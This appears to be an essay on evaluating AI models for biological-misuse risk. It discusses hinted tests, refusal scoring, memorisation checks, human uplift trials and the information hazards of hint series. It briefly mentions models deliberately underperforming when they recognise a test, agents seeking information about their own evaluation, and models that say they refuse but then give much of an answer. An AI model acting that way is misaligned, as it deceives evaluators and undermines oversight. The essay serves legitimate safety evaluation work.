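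Subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound on the difference. D could have answered between 20 and 70 questions correctly at level 0, depending on how many of the 50 it refused it would have got right. At level 2 it answered 60 correctly and refused none. The facts may therefore have raised its number of correct answers by as many as 40 or lowered it by as many as 10, and no method of counting can narrow that range.

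Changes of this size are realistic. Counting refusals as successes added 4 points to Astra's score on faulty published protocols, 7 on virology, 15 on unpublished protocols and 27 on tacit knowledge. OpenAI attributes some very large jumps in Astra's reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater capability. The LessWrong commentary *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next* likewise describes the few large increases as likely artefacts of the adjustment.

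Leaving out refused questions, as SecureBio does for its question-and-answer tests, creates a different problem, because the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. On one SecureBio test, Claude Opus 4 outscored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, but it had refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.5 almost none. In a hinted test, the set of answered questions can also change from level to level. E's rise from 44% to 75% could mean that the facts helped, or that E had begun refusing the questions it used to get wrong.

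SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes said it wouldn't help and then gave much of the answer. In one planning task, it said this in every run and still often met many of the grading criteria. A program that looks for refusal phrases would wrongly count those replies as full refusals.

The most direct fix for refusals is to test a helpful-only version of the model, which should refuse little at any hint level. But it is still a different model, and removing refusals doesn't guarantee a higher score. On OpenAI's protein-function test, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. If only the ordinary version is available, the evaluator can compare two hint levels using only the questions the model answered at both, and publish how many questions it got right, got wrong and refused so that readers can calculate other measures.

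Premise 4 would also be false if a model recognised the test and deliberately did badly at some levels, and none of these ways of counting refusals would detect this.

### Right answers without hints

When a model is already right at level 0, as model A is, hints can't show whether it recalled the answer or reasoned to it, because it should stay right at every later level in both cases. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to change the question so that a remembered answer is no longer correct, since better hints or more levels wouldn't help.

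The mildest change to a question is to reword it while keeping the same answer. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models on 100 MMLU questions in three forms: the original, a paraphrase, and a version that described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by nearly 20 points in each.

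The study is too small to give a reliable estimate, with about 17 questions per subject. Its results by subject also put the average on the originals at 66.0% instead of 61.5%, which would make the fall 11.5 points instead of 7.0. GPT-4o wrote all the new versions, and its score rose by 9 points on the paraphrases, perhaps because its own wording was easier for it to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the originals, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

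Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) reword questions more radically in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, replacing each one with an entity, an attribute and a context. "What is the capital of Australia?" would become the entity "Australia" and the attribute "capital", with no context needed. They estimate that the models they tested knew 19.6% of the knowledge points in MMLU only by rote and had properly mastered 19.0%.

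Xu and colleagues also found that remembering a question doesn't guarantee a right answer. They classed a question as memorised if a model could reproduce its answer options exactly when given only the question. About 7% of MMLU met this definition for three small models from 2023 and 2024. Accuracy on those questions was 47% lower than on the rest, even though most of them weren't among the difficult ones. So evidence that a model has seen a question isn't enough to classify its right answer as recall.

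Evidence that a model has seen a question can be doubtful. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option, or one word of the question, and asked models to fill the gap. This method flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised on average, but a model can often guess a missing word from its context, and a hidden option may share words with the visible ones. Exact reproduction of a hidden option is probably a better indicator, and the models managed it only 14% of the time.

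Rewording can at most separate recall from comprehension. A lower score after rewording may also mean that the new version is harder. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) compared two sets of chemistry questions on the same Indian school syllabus, one from textbooks and one from a competitive entrance exam. Models scored on average 13 points lower on the exam questions. The exam questions differed in more than wording, since they needed more steps, but the gap shows how much difficulty can vary when the underlying knowledge stays the same.

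In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the right option in each multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model had to reject every other option instead of picking out a familiar answer. On average, models lost 57% of their accuracy on 13,346 MMLU questions and 50% on 950 questions from a university-entrance test that had never been public. The smaller loss on the private questions fits the idea that models had memorised some of the public ones, though the two sets also differ in subject and level.

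| Model | Original MMLU questions (%) | With "None of the other answers" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |

GPT-3.5's 9% score shows the main weakness of this method. Blind guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. In real exams, "none of the others" is common but seldom correct, and a model may have learned that pattern. A fall in accuracy could therefore reflect avoidance of the option as well as reliance on memory. As a control, researchers could add "none of the others" to questions whose right answer is still present and measure how often the model chooses it. If it almost never does, its failures on the changed questions are weak evidence that it relied on memory.

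The models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, kept more of their accuracy than most. All these models are old, and current ones may lose much less. The method also doesn't work for open answers or agent tasks, which make up much of current biological testing.

Changing the numbers in a question changes the answer, so a memorized answer becomes wrong. Sánchez Salido and colleagues describe earlier work that did this for MATH, a public set of mathematics problems, and defined the "reasoning gap" as a model's accuracy on the original problems minus its accuracy on the altered ones. Baranwal and Vyas used several checks for leaked questions, including altering numbers and formulas, and found possible exposure in only about 8% of their 4,100 questions.

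A small gap rules out simple recall of the answer, but only changing a rule, as with the eight-day week, can separate a practised routine from reasoning. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so they should be about as easy to calculate with as the old ones. In biology, facts depend on one another, so changing one measured value may make the rest of the question false. The method is therefore easier to use in harmless calculation problems than in real misuse tests.

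If a test uses unpublished material, as Bio-Probe does, a model cannot answer from memory. Two of OpenAI's troubleshooting tests can be roughly compared, because one uses published laboratory protocols and the other uses unpublished ones. Astra scored 41% on the test with published protocols and 48% on the test with unpublished ones, before any adjustment for refusals.

If Astra relied mainly on remembering published protocols, it should have found the published test easier. Human experts did. Their 80th-percentile score, which OpenAI uses as a benchmark, is 54% on the published test and 36% on the unpublished one. The comparison is modest evidence that Astra's troubleshooting is not mostly recall, but the tests have different questions, rubrics and experts (19 on the published test and 12 on the unpublished one). Unpublished questions are also expensive to collect, and they are no longer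 safe from contamination once someone publishes the results.

### Classifying model A

Altered questions and hints are more useful together than separately. If the evaluator changes the numbers in the 62 questions that model A answered correctly at level 0, A can no longer rely on a stored answer. If A then gets a question wrong, the evaluator can use hints to find out why.

The evaluator would first ask the 62 original questions again. Some of A's right answers were probably lucky, so it might get only 60 this time, and the evaluator would use that score as the baseline. The evaluator would then check whether the altered questions are simply harder by giving both versions to model B along with the relevant facts. If B gets 45 of the originals right and 44 of the altered ones, the changes barely affected the difficulty for a model that can combine facts.

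A's scores on the altered questions could then follow one of three patterns, all invented:

| Right answers out of 62 altered questions | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | 57 | 59 | 60 | A worked out the original answers, or applied a practised routine |
| Large fall, then recovery with facts | 18 | 51 | 58 | A had recalled the answers and lacked the facts, but it can combine them |
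| Large fall, no recovery until level 3 | 18 | 21 | 56 | A had recalled the answers and has trouble combining facts |

The original hint curve is compatible with all three rows. In the middle row, A resembles B, a similarity that memorised answers had hidden. In the bottom row, A resembles C, even though A began 42 points ahead.

If A's score barely changes, the evaluator still has to find out whether A was reasoning or following a routine. Replacing the 24-hour day with a 30-hour one would test this, because A would have to adapt the usual method of converting between time zones. If A's score fell from 57 to 20, most of its earlier success would count as comprehension. A fall could also mean that A doesn't adopt the imaginary rule, so the evaluator should include a few simple questions that use the rule directly, such as what time it is five hours after 28:00. A model that answers "03:00"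 is using the 30-hour day.

If A's score falls sharply, rewording the original questions shows how it had stored the answers. A model that fails the reworded questions probably remembered particular sentences. A model that passes them but fails when the numbers change had stored the answers in a more flexible form, which counts as comprehension.

A probably did not answer all 62 questions the same way. It might have remembered 20 answers, applied a routine to 25 and reasoned its way through the rest. Classifying individual questions takes several runs of every version, and some results will make no sense, such as when A fails the reworded question but succeeds on the one with a new rule. It is better to report those questions as unclassified than to force them into a category.

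## Whether hinted scores measure uplift

Even if an evaluator could classify all of model A's answers, the results would describe only the model. The known-threat threshold concerns how much a model helps a person, which depends partly on what the person could have done without it.

Uplift is a person's chance of success with the model minus the same person's chance without it, when the person's other resources stay the same:

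uplift = *P*(success with the model) − *P*(success without the model)

Those other resources include training, time, money, equipment and documents. A model's uplift therefore depends on who uses it. The same model may help a student a great deal and a professor hardly at all. Researchers also report uplift as a ratio, which can make the same result sound larger. A rise from 10% to 40% is an increase of 30 percentage points, but it multiplies the chance of success by four and the odds by six.

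A hinted score lacks most of what this definition requires. There is no comparison group, because nobody attempts the task without the model. There is also no real user, who would have to think of the question and would have no answer key. Instead, the evaluator writes a clear question and checks the answer against a key. The test also involves no physical work, so it can't show whether someone could carry out a correct instruction.

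### How a document can raise scores and reduce uplift

Suppose beginners try to bake a good loaf in the mountain town, where dough rises too fast. Some of them have a guide to baking at high altitude. These are their invented success rates:

| | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Guide | 30% | 42% | 12 points |

The guide raises the success rate of people who use the model from 40% to 42%, but uplift falls from 30 points to 12 because the guide already contains much of what the model would have provided. An evaluator who tested only people using the model would miss this fall and conclude that the guide made the model slightly more useful.

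The change in uplift is the guide's effect on people with the model minus its effect on people without it, or (42 − 40) − (30 − 10) = −18 points. A hint curve can provide evidence only about the effect on people with the model, and even that evidence comes from a model working alone.

A document can also increase uplift. If the guide consisted of technical tables that beginners couldn't read, their success rate might stay at 10% without the model but rise to 60% with it, an uplift of 50 points. An open-book score could rise in both cases, so the evaluator can't use it to tell which one applies.

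People can be more dangerous even when the model gives them less uplift. In the table, those with both the guide and the model succeed most often. Uplift is how much their success rate would fall without the model, which a developer needs to know when deciding on safeguards. Someone deciding whether to publish the guide would care more about its 20-point effect on people who have no model.

For real weapons, the success rate without the model is unknown. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that deliberate biological attacks have been so few and varied that there is almost no data for estimating it. Researchers therefore use written tasks or benign proxies, which are harmless tasks that need the same skills as dangerous ones. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, treats precisely specified human baselines as critical for judging how much a new model adds.

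High test scores have not always been matched by measured uplift. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 correctly answered 60% to 75% of the questions in WMDP, the public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, while earlier studies of a range of models found no significant uplift over the internet alone. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison shows why a high score can't replace a trial with a control group.

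### Novices with models and novices with the internet

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, compared novices who could use both AI models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the internet-only group's search results had no AI summaries. The study used eight sets of biology-related tasks, including SecureBio's virology test, World Class Bio and LAB-Bench. All the tasks were done on paper or on a computer, and the longest took up to 13 hours.

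Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks. Each of these 47 worked either with models or without them, and usually did one task.

Novices had an adjusted accuracy of about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. That gain of around 12 points is large relative to the 5% baseline, and the ratio between the two figures is about 3.4. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but they give the interval as an odds ratio, and the 4.16 is probably one too.

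On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts with internet access. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, and experts scored 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

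Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. On a molecular biology test, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Novices with models did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. That result is less reliable because some participants had found questions from the test online.

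A test of the model alone would therefore have overestimated what these novices achieved with it on LAB-Bench by 18 points. This may be partly because they trusted the models too little. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. If users learn to defer more, or hand the whole task to an agent, their results should move closer to the model's. For work on a computer, the model's score may be a reasonable forecast of what later users can do with the model, but it doesn't measure what they could do without it.

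Deferring to a model leads to errors when the model is wrong. Even when they used models, novices who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time.

The exception among the eight task sets was long-form virology, where novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had received the key published paper for the task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding the right literature to reading one paper. Scale AI likewise says in its summary that the paper "likely reduced the marginal benefit" of the models.

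That would be a real case of the baking guide, but the evidence is weak. No group did the task without the paper, so nobody knows whether uplift would have been larger without it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions to participants, and models refused some requests. A better design would have four groups, one for each combination of having or not having the paper and the models. These groups match the four cells of the baking table, and an evaluator needs all four to measure how a document changes uplift.

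### What happened in a laboratory

None of these tasks required physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested such work in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked for eight weeks, without instruction, on five tasks that served as a benign proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

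Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but with so few successes the result is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

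Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means the expected jump from 19% to 40%. But a rise from 6.6% to 17% would fit the interval, and a safety team might well call that large.

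People with models did better on smaller outcomes. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next study to test than as a finding.

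Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. It also raises the problem of how future trials can search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an attempt to do this for the Active Site trial. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al.), looks closely at the DNA assembly task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a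 suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 assembled the DNA correctly. According to the participants' notebooks, many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

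Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice, but that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope much better with poorly written prompts. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at bench work. Another trial with people is needed to measure how much their success rate rises with better advice.

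A hinted test of this step could have revealed the weakness before the trial, at a small fraction of the trial's cost. It might also have shown whether the models lacked a fact about the materials or couldn't combine the facts they had. But the evaluator would have written a clear question, and these models did much worse with unclear ones. To estimate what a novice would get from a model, evaluators could make level 0 a question that a novice wrote.

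### Can hint levels stand for different users?

Treating each hint level as a type of user might be a cheaper way to include users in the test. Someone with no training can only ask the question, as at level 0. A student might know the relevant principle, a specialist could supply the facts, and an expert who is almost finished could describe most of the solution. The hint curve would then show how much a person has to know before the model becomes useful to them.

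This argument has some merit, because a model that succeeds at level 0 can help more people than one that must first be given the facts, and a hint curve can show this difference. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) expect a state weapons programme to ask detailed technical questions and a small extremist group to ask basic ones. They therefore had both experts and people with little biological training write questions for their benchmark of bacterial threats.

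The main objection is that a user who knows more needs the model less. Suppose people with different amounts of knowledge answer questions like the one about the flight to Honolulu. Without a model, they succeed at the rates below. With one, they copy the answers of model B, the invented model that lacked facts but could combine them.

| What the user knows | Without a model | With model B | Uplift |
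|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| The principle | 15% | 35% | 20 points |
| The facts as well | 60% | 68% | 8 points |
| Nearly the whole solution | 88% | 90% | 2 points |

B's score rises at every level, but uplift peaks among people who know only the principle and then almost disappears. B's 90% is not a sign of danger from experts, because these experts would do almost as well without it. Hints can also reduce the room for uplift among real people. In the trivia study by Mozafari and colleagues, people with hints and no model scored 80.2%, so even a perfect model could have added only about 20 points.

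People also don't acquire knowledge in the order of the hint levels. A technician may know many facts without the principle that connects them, and someone with a stolen document may have nearly the whole solution without understanding any of it. A level-2 hint contains only relevant, correct facts, but real users believe some false things, and a novice describing a failed experiment may leave out the one detail that matters.

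A fixed hint can also make a user look less capable than they are. A person can ask follow-up questions, try another model or watch a video, and may learn the facts they lacked at the start. So a failure at level 0 doesn't show that a novice would fail after a week of conversation.

Hint levels are better used to describe what a user would have to contribute than to represent the user. An evaluator who wants to measure uplift could give people the same harmless questions and hints, and let half of the people at each hint level use the model. Four levels would make eight groups. This would be much cheaper than a laboratory trial and would fill in the "without a model" column, which evaluators otherwise have to guess.

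The same amount of uplift can matter more for some groups than for others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states may get less relative uplift because they are already capable, but a modest improvement could matter more when they can combine it with specialists, private data and advanced equipment. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise, and warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratories.

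### One kind of novice, or many kinds of adversary

Two recent projects handle differences between users in almost opposite ways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines one type of user precisely and includes a control group (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In the biological part of the study, participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, but could not have completed a major or minor in biology. The researchers deliberately excluded people with no training and people with more.

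Amazon and the research company Nemesys Insights ran the study with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans for fictional scenarios. One group worked with a model on the first day. Another worked with only the internet, and a third started with only the internet, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones involved a model.

This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, which Gupta and colleagues call generative and revisionist uplift. The distinction is useful for graded hints because a person who brings a draft has already given the model part of a solution. In at least one of the four fields, one kind of uplift was significantly positive and the other significantly negative. A model can therefore help people who have no draft and hinder those who do, or the reverse.

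The framework counts uplift as material only if the improvement is statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological field met this standard. Yet experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, both above the framework's 10% threshold. A test of answer quality alone would have flagged all four fields.

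The study could have missed moderate effects when it found "no material uplift", because it had around 45 people in each group and corrected for many comparisons. A model that helped people write new plans but not revise old ones would also fall short of the standard for material uplift, although a novice might need only the first kind of help. The revision result, however, is biased toward finding uplift. No group spent a second day revising its plans without the model, so the extra time could account for some of any improvement. The experts were also judging plans that nobody would carry out.

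The Biothreat Benchmark argues that information that greatly helps a low-skilled terrorist may be useless to a state weapons scientist, so its 1,010 prompts cover a range of users and stages of an attack. It has no control group of people working without a model. Instead, it keeps only prompts that an ordinary web search can't easily answer and treats a good enough answer as a sign of uplift.

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried this on an unnamed open model in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, with 15 experts rating the answers. The answers averaged 7.3 out of 10 for accuracy, but only 4.8 out of 10 for completeness and 1.6 out of 5 for novelty. About 10% passed the lower, more cautious threshold for accuracy, completeness and danger combined, and 1% passed the stricter one. The researchers concluded that the model posed a relatively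 low risk.

Search difficulty is a reasonable substitute for a control group when the user is an impatient novice, but a weaker one for other users. Some prompts qualified because the answer would take several hours to find, and an attacker with months to prepare would save only those hours. A specialist might already know the answer. The pilot's results are grouped by stage of attack and by why a search fails, not by type of adversary, so they don't show who would benefit.

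The two projects share several authors, including Gary Ackerman and Brandon Behlendorf, and could complement each other. Researchers could use the benchmark to find questions that a model answers unusually well, then run a controlled study to test whether those answers help a particular group. Graded hints would fit best in the first stage, because they can show why a model fails but not whether anyone benefits when it succeeds.

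### Whether recall is enough to be dangerous

For a known threat, an evaluator concerned with uplift has a good case for ignoring the difference between recall and reasoning. A novice who follows a correct instruction gets the same result whether the model remembered it or worked it out. At level 0, model A answers 62 questions correctly and model B answers 20, so A is more useful to someone who can only ask the question, even if all 62 answers came from memory. Subtracting the remembered answers from A's score would hide this advantage.

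The novice needs reliable advice. If a task has five steps and the model gives correct advice on each one 62% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. At 95% per step, it is 77%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the novice never notices one. In a laboratory, some mistakes become obvious when the cells die, and the person can try again. But novices in the Scale AI study were overconfident, which suggests that many errors would go unnoticed.

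One objection is that a model that only recalls public information gives people nothing they couldn't find themselves. Ackerman and colleagues say that accurately repeating such information is unlikely to change what an attacker can do, but that finding it much faster would itself be a form of uplift. Novices may also fail to find much of what is public. In the Scale AI study, participants who had only the internet averaged about 5% despite having plenty of time, though several of the tests deliberately ask for knowledge that is hard to find online.

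A stronger objection comes from the Active Site trial. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, a standard procedure for which they could give step-by-step instructions. They often failed when participants needed advice about the particular pieces of DNA they were working with. Recall may be enough for the routine parts of a known task but not for steps that depend on the user's own materials. The trial can't confirm this, because nobody checked which advice came from memory, but it suggests that meeting even the known-threat threshold requires some comprehension or reasoning.

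The case for separating recall from reasoning is much stronger for novel threats, because a model that only remembers published work could not replace the specialist that Anthropic's CB-2 describes. High accuracy on known material, like the open model's 7.3 out of 10, is weak evidence that a model could replace that specialist.

But the user can also do the reasoning, and an expert may need only one obscure fact from the model. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers help to experts, so recall could contribute to crossing it even if the model produces no original ideas. A low reasoning score is therefore more reassuring about a model working alone than about one used by a good scientist.

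Some companies put both dangers in one threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework of the technology company G42, which covers both a model that enables someone with introductory knowledge of biology to develop a weapon and one that helps design new weapons. G42 also proposes safe laboratory studies with and without a model. Those studies would be a good test of the first danger, but novices' success at a known procedure reveals little about whether a model helps design new weapons.

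Whether a model recalls answers or reasons them out also affects which safeguards are likely to work. If model A's answers come from memory, its developer could remove the relevant documents from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and A's level-0 score should fall. Removing documents would do less to stop model B, which can work out many answers once someone supplies the facts. B's developer would need safeguards that still work when the user provides a document.

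## The hazards that hints carry

Anyone who obtained a set of graded hints could give them to model B. In the invented test, the level-2 hints would raise B's success rate from 20% to 68%. Hints can also help people who have no model, as they did in the trivia study by Mozafari and colleagues. This is harmless when the answer is an album or a landing time, but an attacker would want hints for a question about a weapon.

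### Why a series is more dangerous than its questions

Suppose a rival wants to copy a bakery in the mountain town, where dough rises too fast. The rival learns very little from the question "How does this bakery stop its loaves from collapsing?" The level-1 hint gives the principle that low air pressure makes dough rise faster. Level 2 lists the three facts about yeast, water and timing that the solution needs, and level 3 describes nearly the whole method.

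The rival could find all three facts in a library but wouldn't know which three to look for. If the library holds 1,000 facts about bread, there are about 166 million ways to choose three, so a hint that picks the right ones supplies up to log₂(166,000,000), or about 27 bits of information. The hint would save an experienced baker less work, because he would already ignore most of the 1,000 facts. A hint can also give the order of steps. Ten steps can go in about 3.6 million orders, so giving the right one supplies up to 22 bits.

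A series of hints also reveals which step blocks progress. Evaluators tend to write questions about steps that experts consider bottlenecks, and the hardest part of the solution often falls between levels 2 and 3. Test results make that part easier to identify, because if most models fail at level 2 and succeed at level 3, the information added at level 3 may well be what a person would struggle with.

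Together with the answer key, the series of hints may amount to instructions. These would probably be more reliable than a chatbot's, because experts have checked them and the rubric may list errors to avoid. That reliability matters most to novices, who often fail to notice wrong answers.

A single leaked series of hints would probably do limited harm, since it usually covers one step, and anyone following correct instructions would still need materials and laboratory skill. A leak of a whole test would be more worrying, because its questions may cover successive stages of the same process.

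### Data, ideas and attention

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes hazards of data, ideas and attention. All three can occur in one series of hints.

| Hazard | What spreads | Where it occurs in a series | In the bakery example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details, such as a blueprint | Levels 2 and 3, and the answer key | Exact quantities and times |
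| Idea | A general idea without the details | Level 1 | Low air pressure is the cause |
| Attention | A sign that something already known is important | Every level, including the question alone | This method is the one worth copying |

Bostrom points out that a general idea may be all a well-prepared person needs, because they can work out the details. A level-1 hint might therefore be decisive for a specialist even if it is useless to a novice. Hint levels rank how much help a solver gets, which is a poor guide to how much harm each hint could do.

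Proof that something is possible can also be hazardous. Bostrom's example is that knowing a nuclear bomb works makes others more likely to build their own. An answer key has a milder version of this effect, because anyone who reads it learns that the problem has a solution.

Attention hazards are the easiest to overlook because every fact in the hint may already be public. An attacker has many possible approaches, most of them bad, and a misuse test narrows the search to the ones that specialists worry about. A well-designed test is more hazardous than a bad one because, as Bostrom argues, defenders' conclusions become more useful to an enemy as the defenders get better at identifying their worst vulnerabilities.

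### Where the material goes

The people who write the hints and the experts who review them are the first to be exposed. They need drafts, comments and earlier versions, which may contain details that the final hints leave out. For example, a dangerous sentence deleted from level 2 remains in the email in which someone suggested it.

The prompts are next exposed when the evaluator sends them to a model on another company's servers. SecureBio's BioTIER, a test of which biological questions models refuse, gives an idea of the scale. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put each of the test's 542 prompts to 52 models ten times, for a total of 281,840 responses. They also had Google's Gemini models rate the prompts for qualities such as detail and practicality. Unless a safety filter had blocked the reply, three more models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, usually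 judged whether it was a refusal.

In practice, comparing that many closed models requires sending them the prompts. BioTIER's prompts are only questions, but a hinted test would also send the models the facts and most of the solution. In the earlier example of 100 questions, four cumulative levels and five runs, 1,000 of the 2,000 conversations would contain the level-2 facts, and 500 of those would also contain the level-3 solution.

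Every conversation leaves a transcript, and the evaluator, the model's provider and whoever grades the answers may end up with copies. Tested agents may also look for this material. According to CSIS, some agents in a July 2026 cyber evaluation sought information about their own test. Answer keys and higher-level hints should therefore be on machines that the tested agent can't reach.

The model's answers can be more dangerous than the hints. A strong model might find a better solution than the one in the answer key, so the evaluator can't judge how sensitive a transcript is from the question alone. Outside testers often work with some safeguards turned off, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An apparent refusal can also contain a solution, as SecureBio found with GPT-5.5, so evaluators should store refusals as securely as other answers.

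Publication exposes the material to everyone, including companies that collect text to train new models. Once a series is in the training data, users of the new model may be able to get its contents by asking an ordinary question, without knowing that the test exists. Training on the series also ruins the test, because a model that has memorized the solutions will answer correctly at level 0. Its hint curve will start high and stay nearly flat, as model A's did.

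A developer that had filtered dangerous documents out of its training data would have particular reason to worry. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use a technical passage when given one. If the filter missed a hint series, the training data would again contain some of the facts the filter was meant to remove.

Evaluators can check for contamination by holding some questions back. Marshall and colleagues keep a hold-out set because developers with access to BioTIER could train their models on its questions, deliberately or not. If scores rise on the shared questions and stay the same on the hidden ones, contamination is a likely cause. But a small hold-out set can reveal only large effects. With 80 shared questions, 20 hidden ones and accuracy around 50%, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy between the two sets is about 25 percentage points.

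### What BioTIER recommends

BioTIER is meant to help developers decide what a model should refuse and what to leave out of its training data. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets.

| Set | Prompts | Recommendation |
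|---|---|---|
| Narrow topics with the highest risk | 249 | Remove from training data, and refuse everyone except researchers who are checking that the removal worked |
| Research with both beneficial and harmful uses | 149 | Refuse the general public, but answer verified scientists |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Always answer |

Of the 398 prompts in the two riskier sets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Other developers have begun to use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% for the Beam model, the second-highest of the 13 models it compares.

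A hint-writer could use the same three sets to classify hints. A hint that a model should refuse to give the public needs at least as much protection as the answer. The writer would need to classify the whole series as well as each hint, because three harmless facts may add up to something in the highest-risk set. BioTIER doesn't test how models handle this kind of build-up, since each prompt is a single message.

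BioTIER also shows why evaluators should run all hint levels at about the same time. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July, weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen by 28 points and GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15. An evaluator who ran level 0 before such a change and level 2 after it could mistake the effect of the new safeguards for an effect of the hint.

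### What protective measures cost

*Benign proxies.* The most obvious protection is to build the test from harmless tasks. In a simulated laboratory test that Turner describes, GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out weeks of genetic work on three harmless organisms, with no guidance once it had started. The usual virology test does cover methods that could be misused but, SecureBio says, leaves out overtly hazardous material.

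Testing with harmless proxies can make an evaluation less valid, because skill with harmless material may not carry over to dangerous material. A model may have read thousands of papers about a common laboratory organism and very few about a dangerous one. A test on the common organism would then overestimate how much the model remembers about the dangerous one. Scores can also be hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI has not yet set a threshold on the simulated laboratory test that would indicate concerning uplift.

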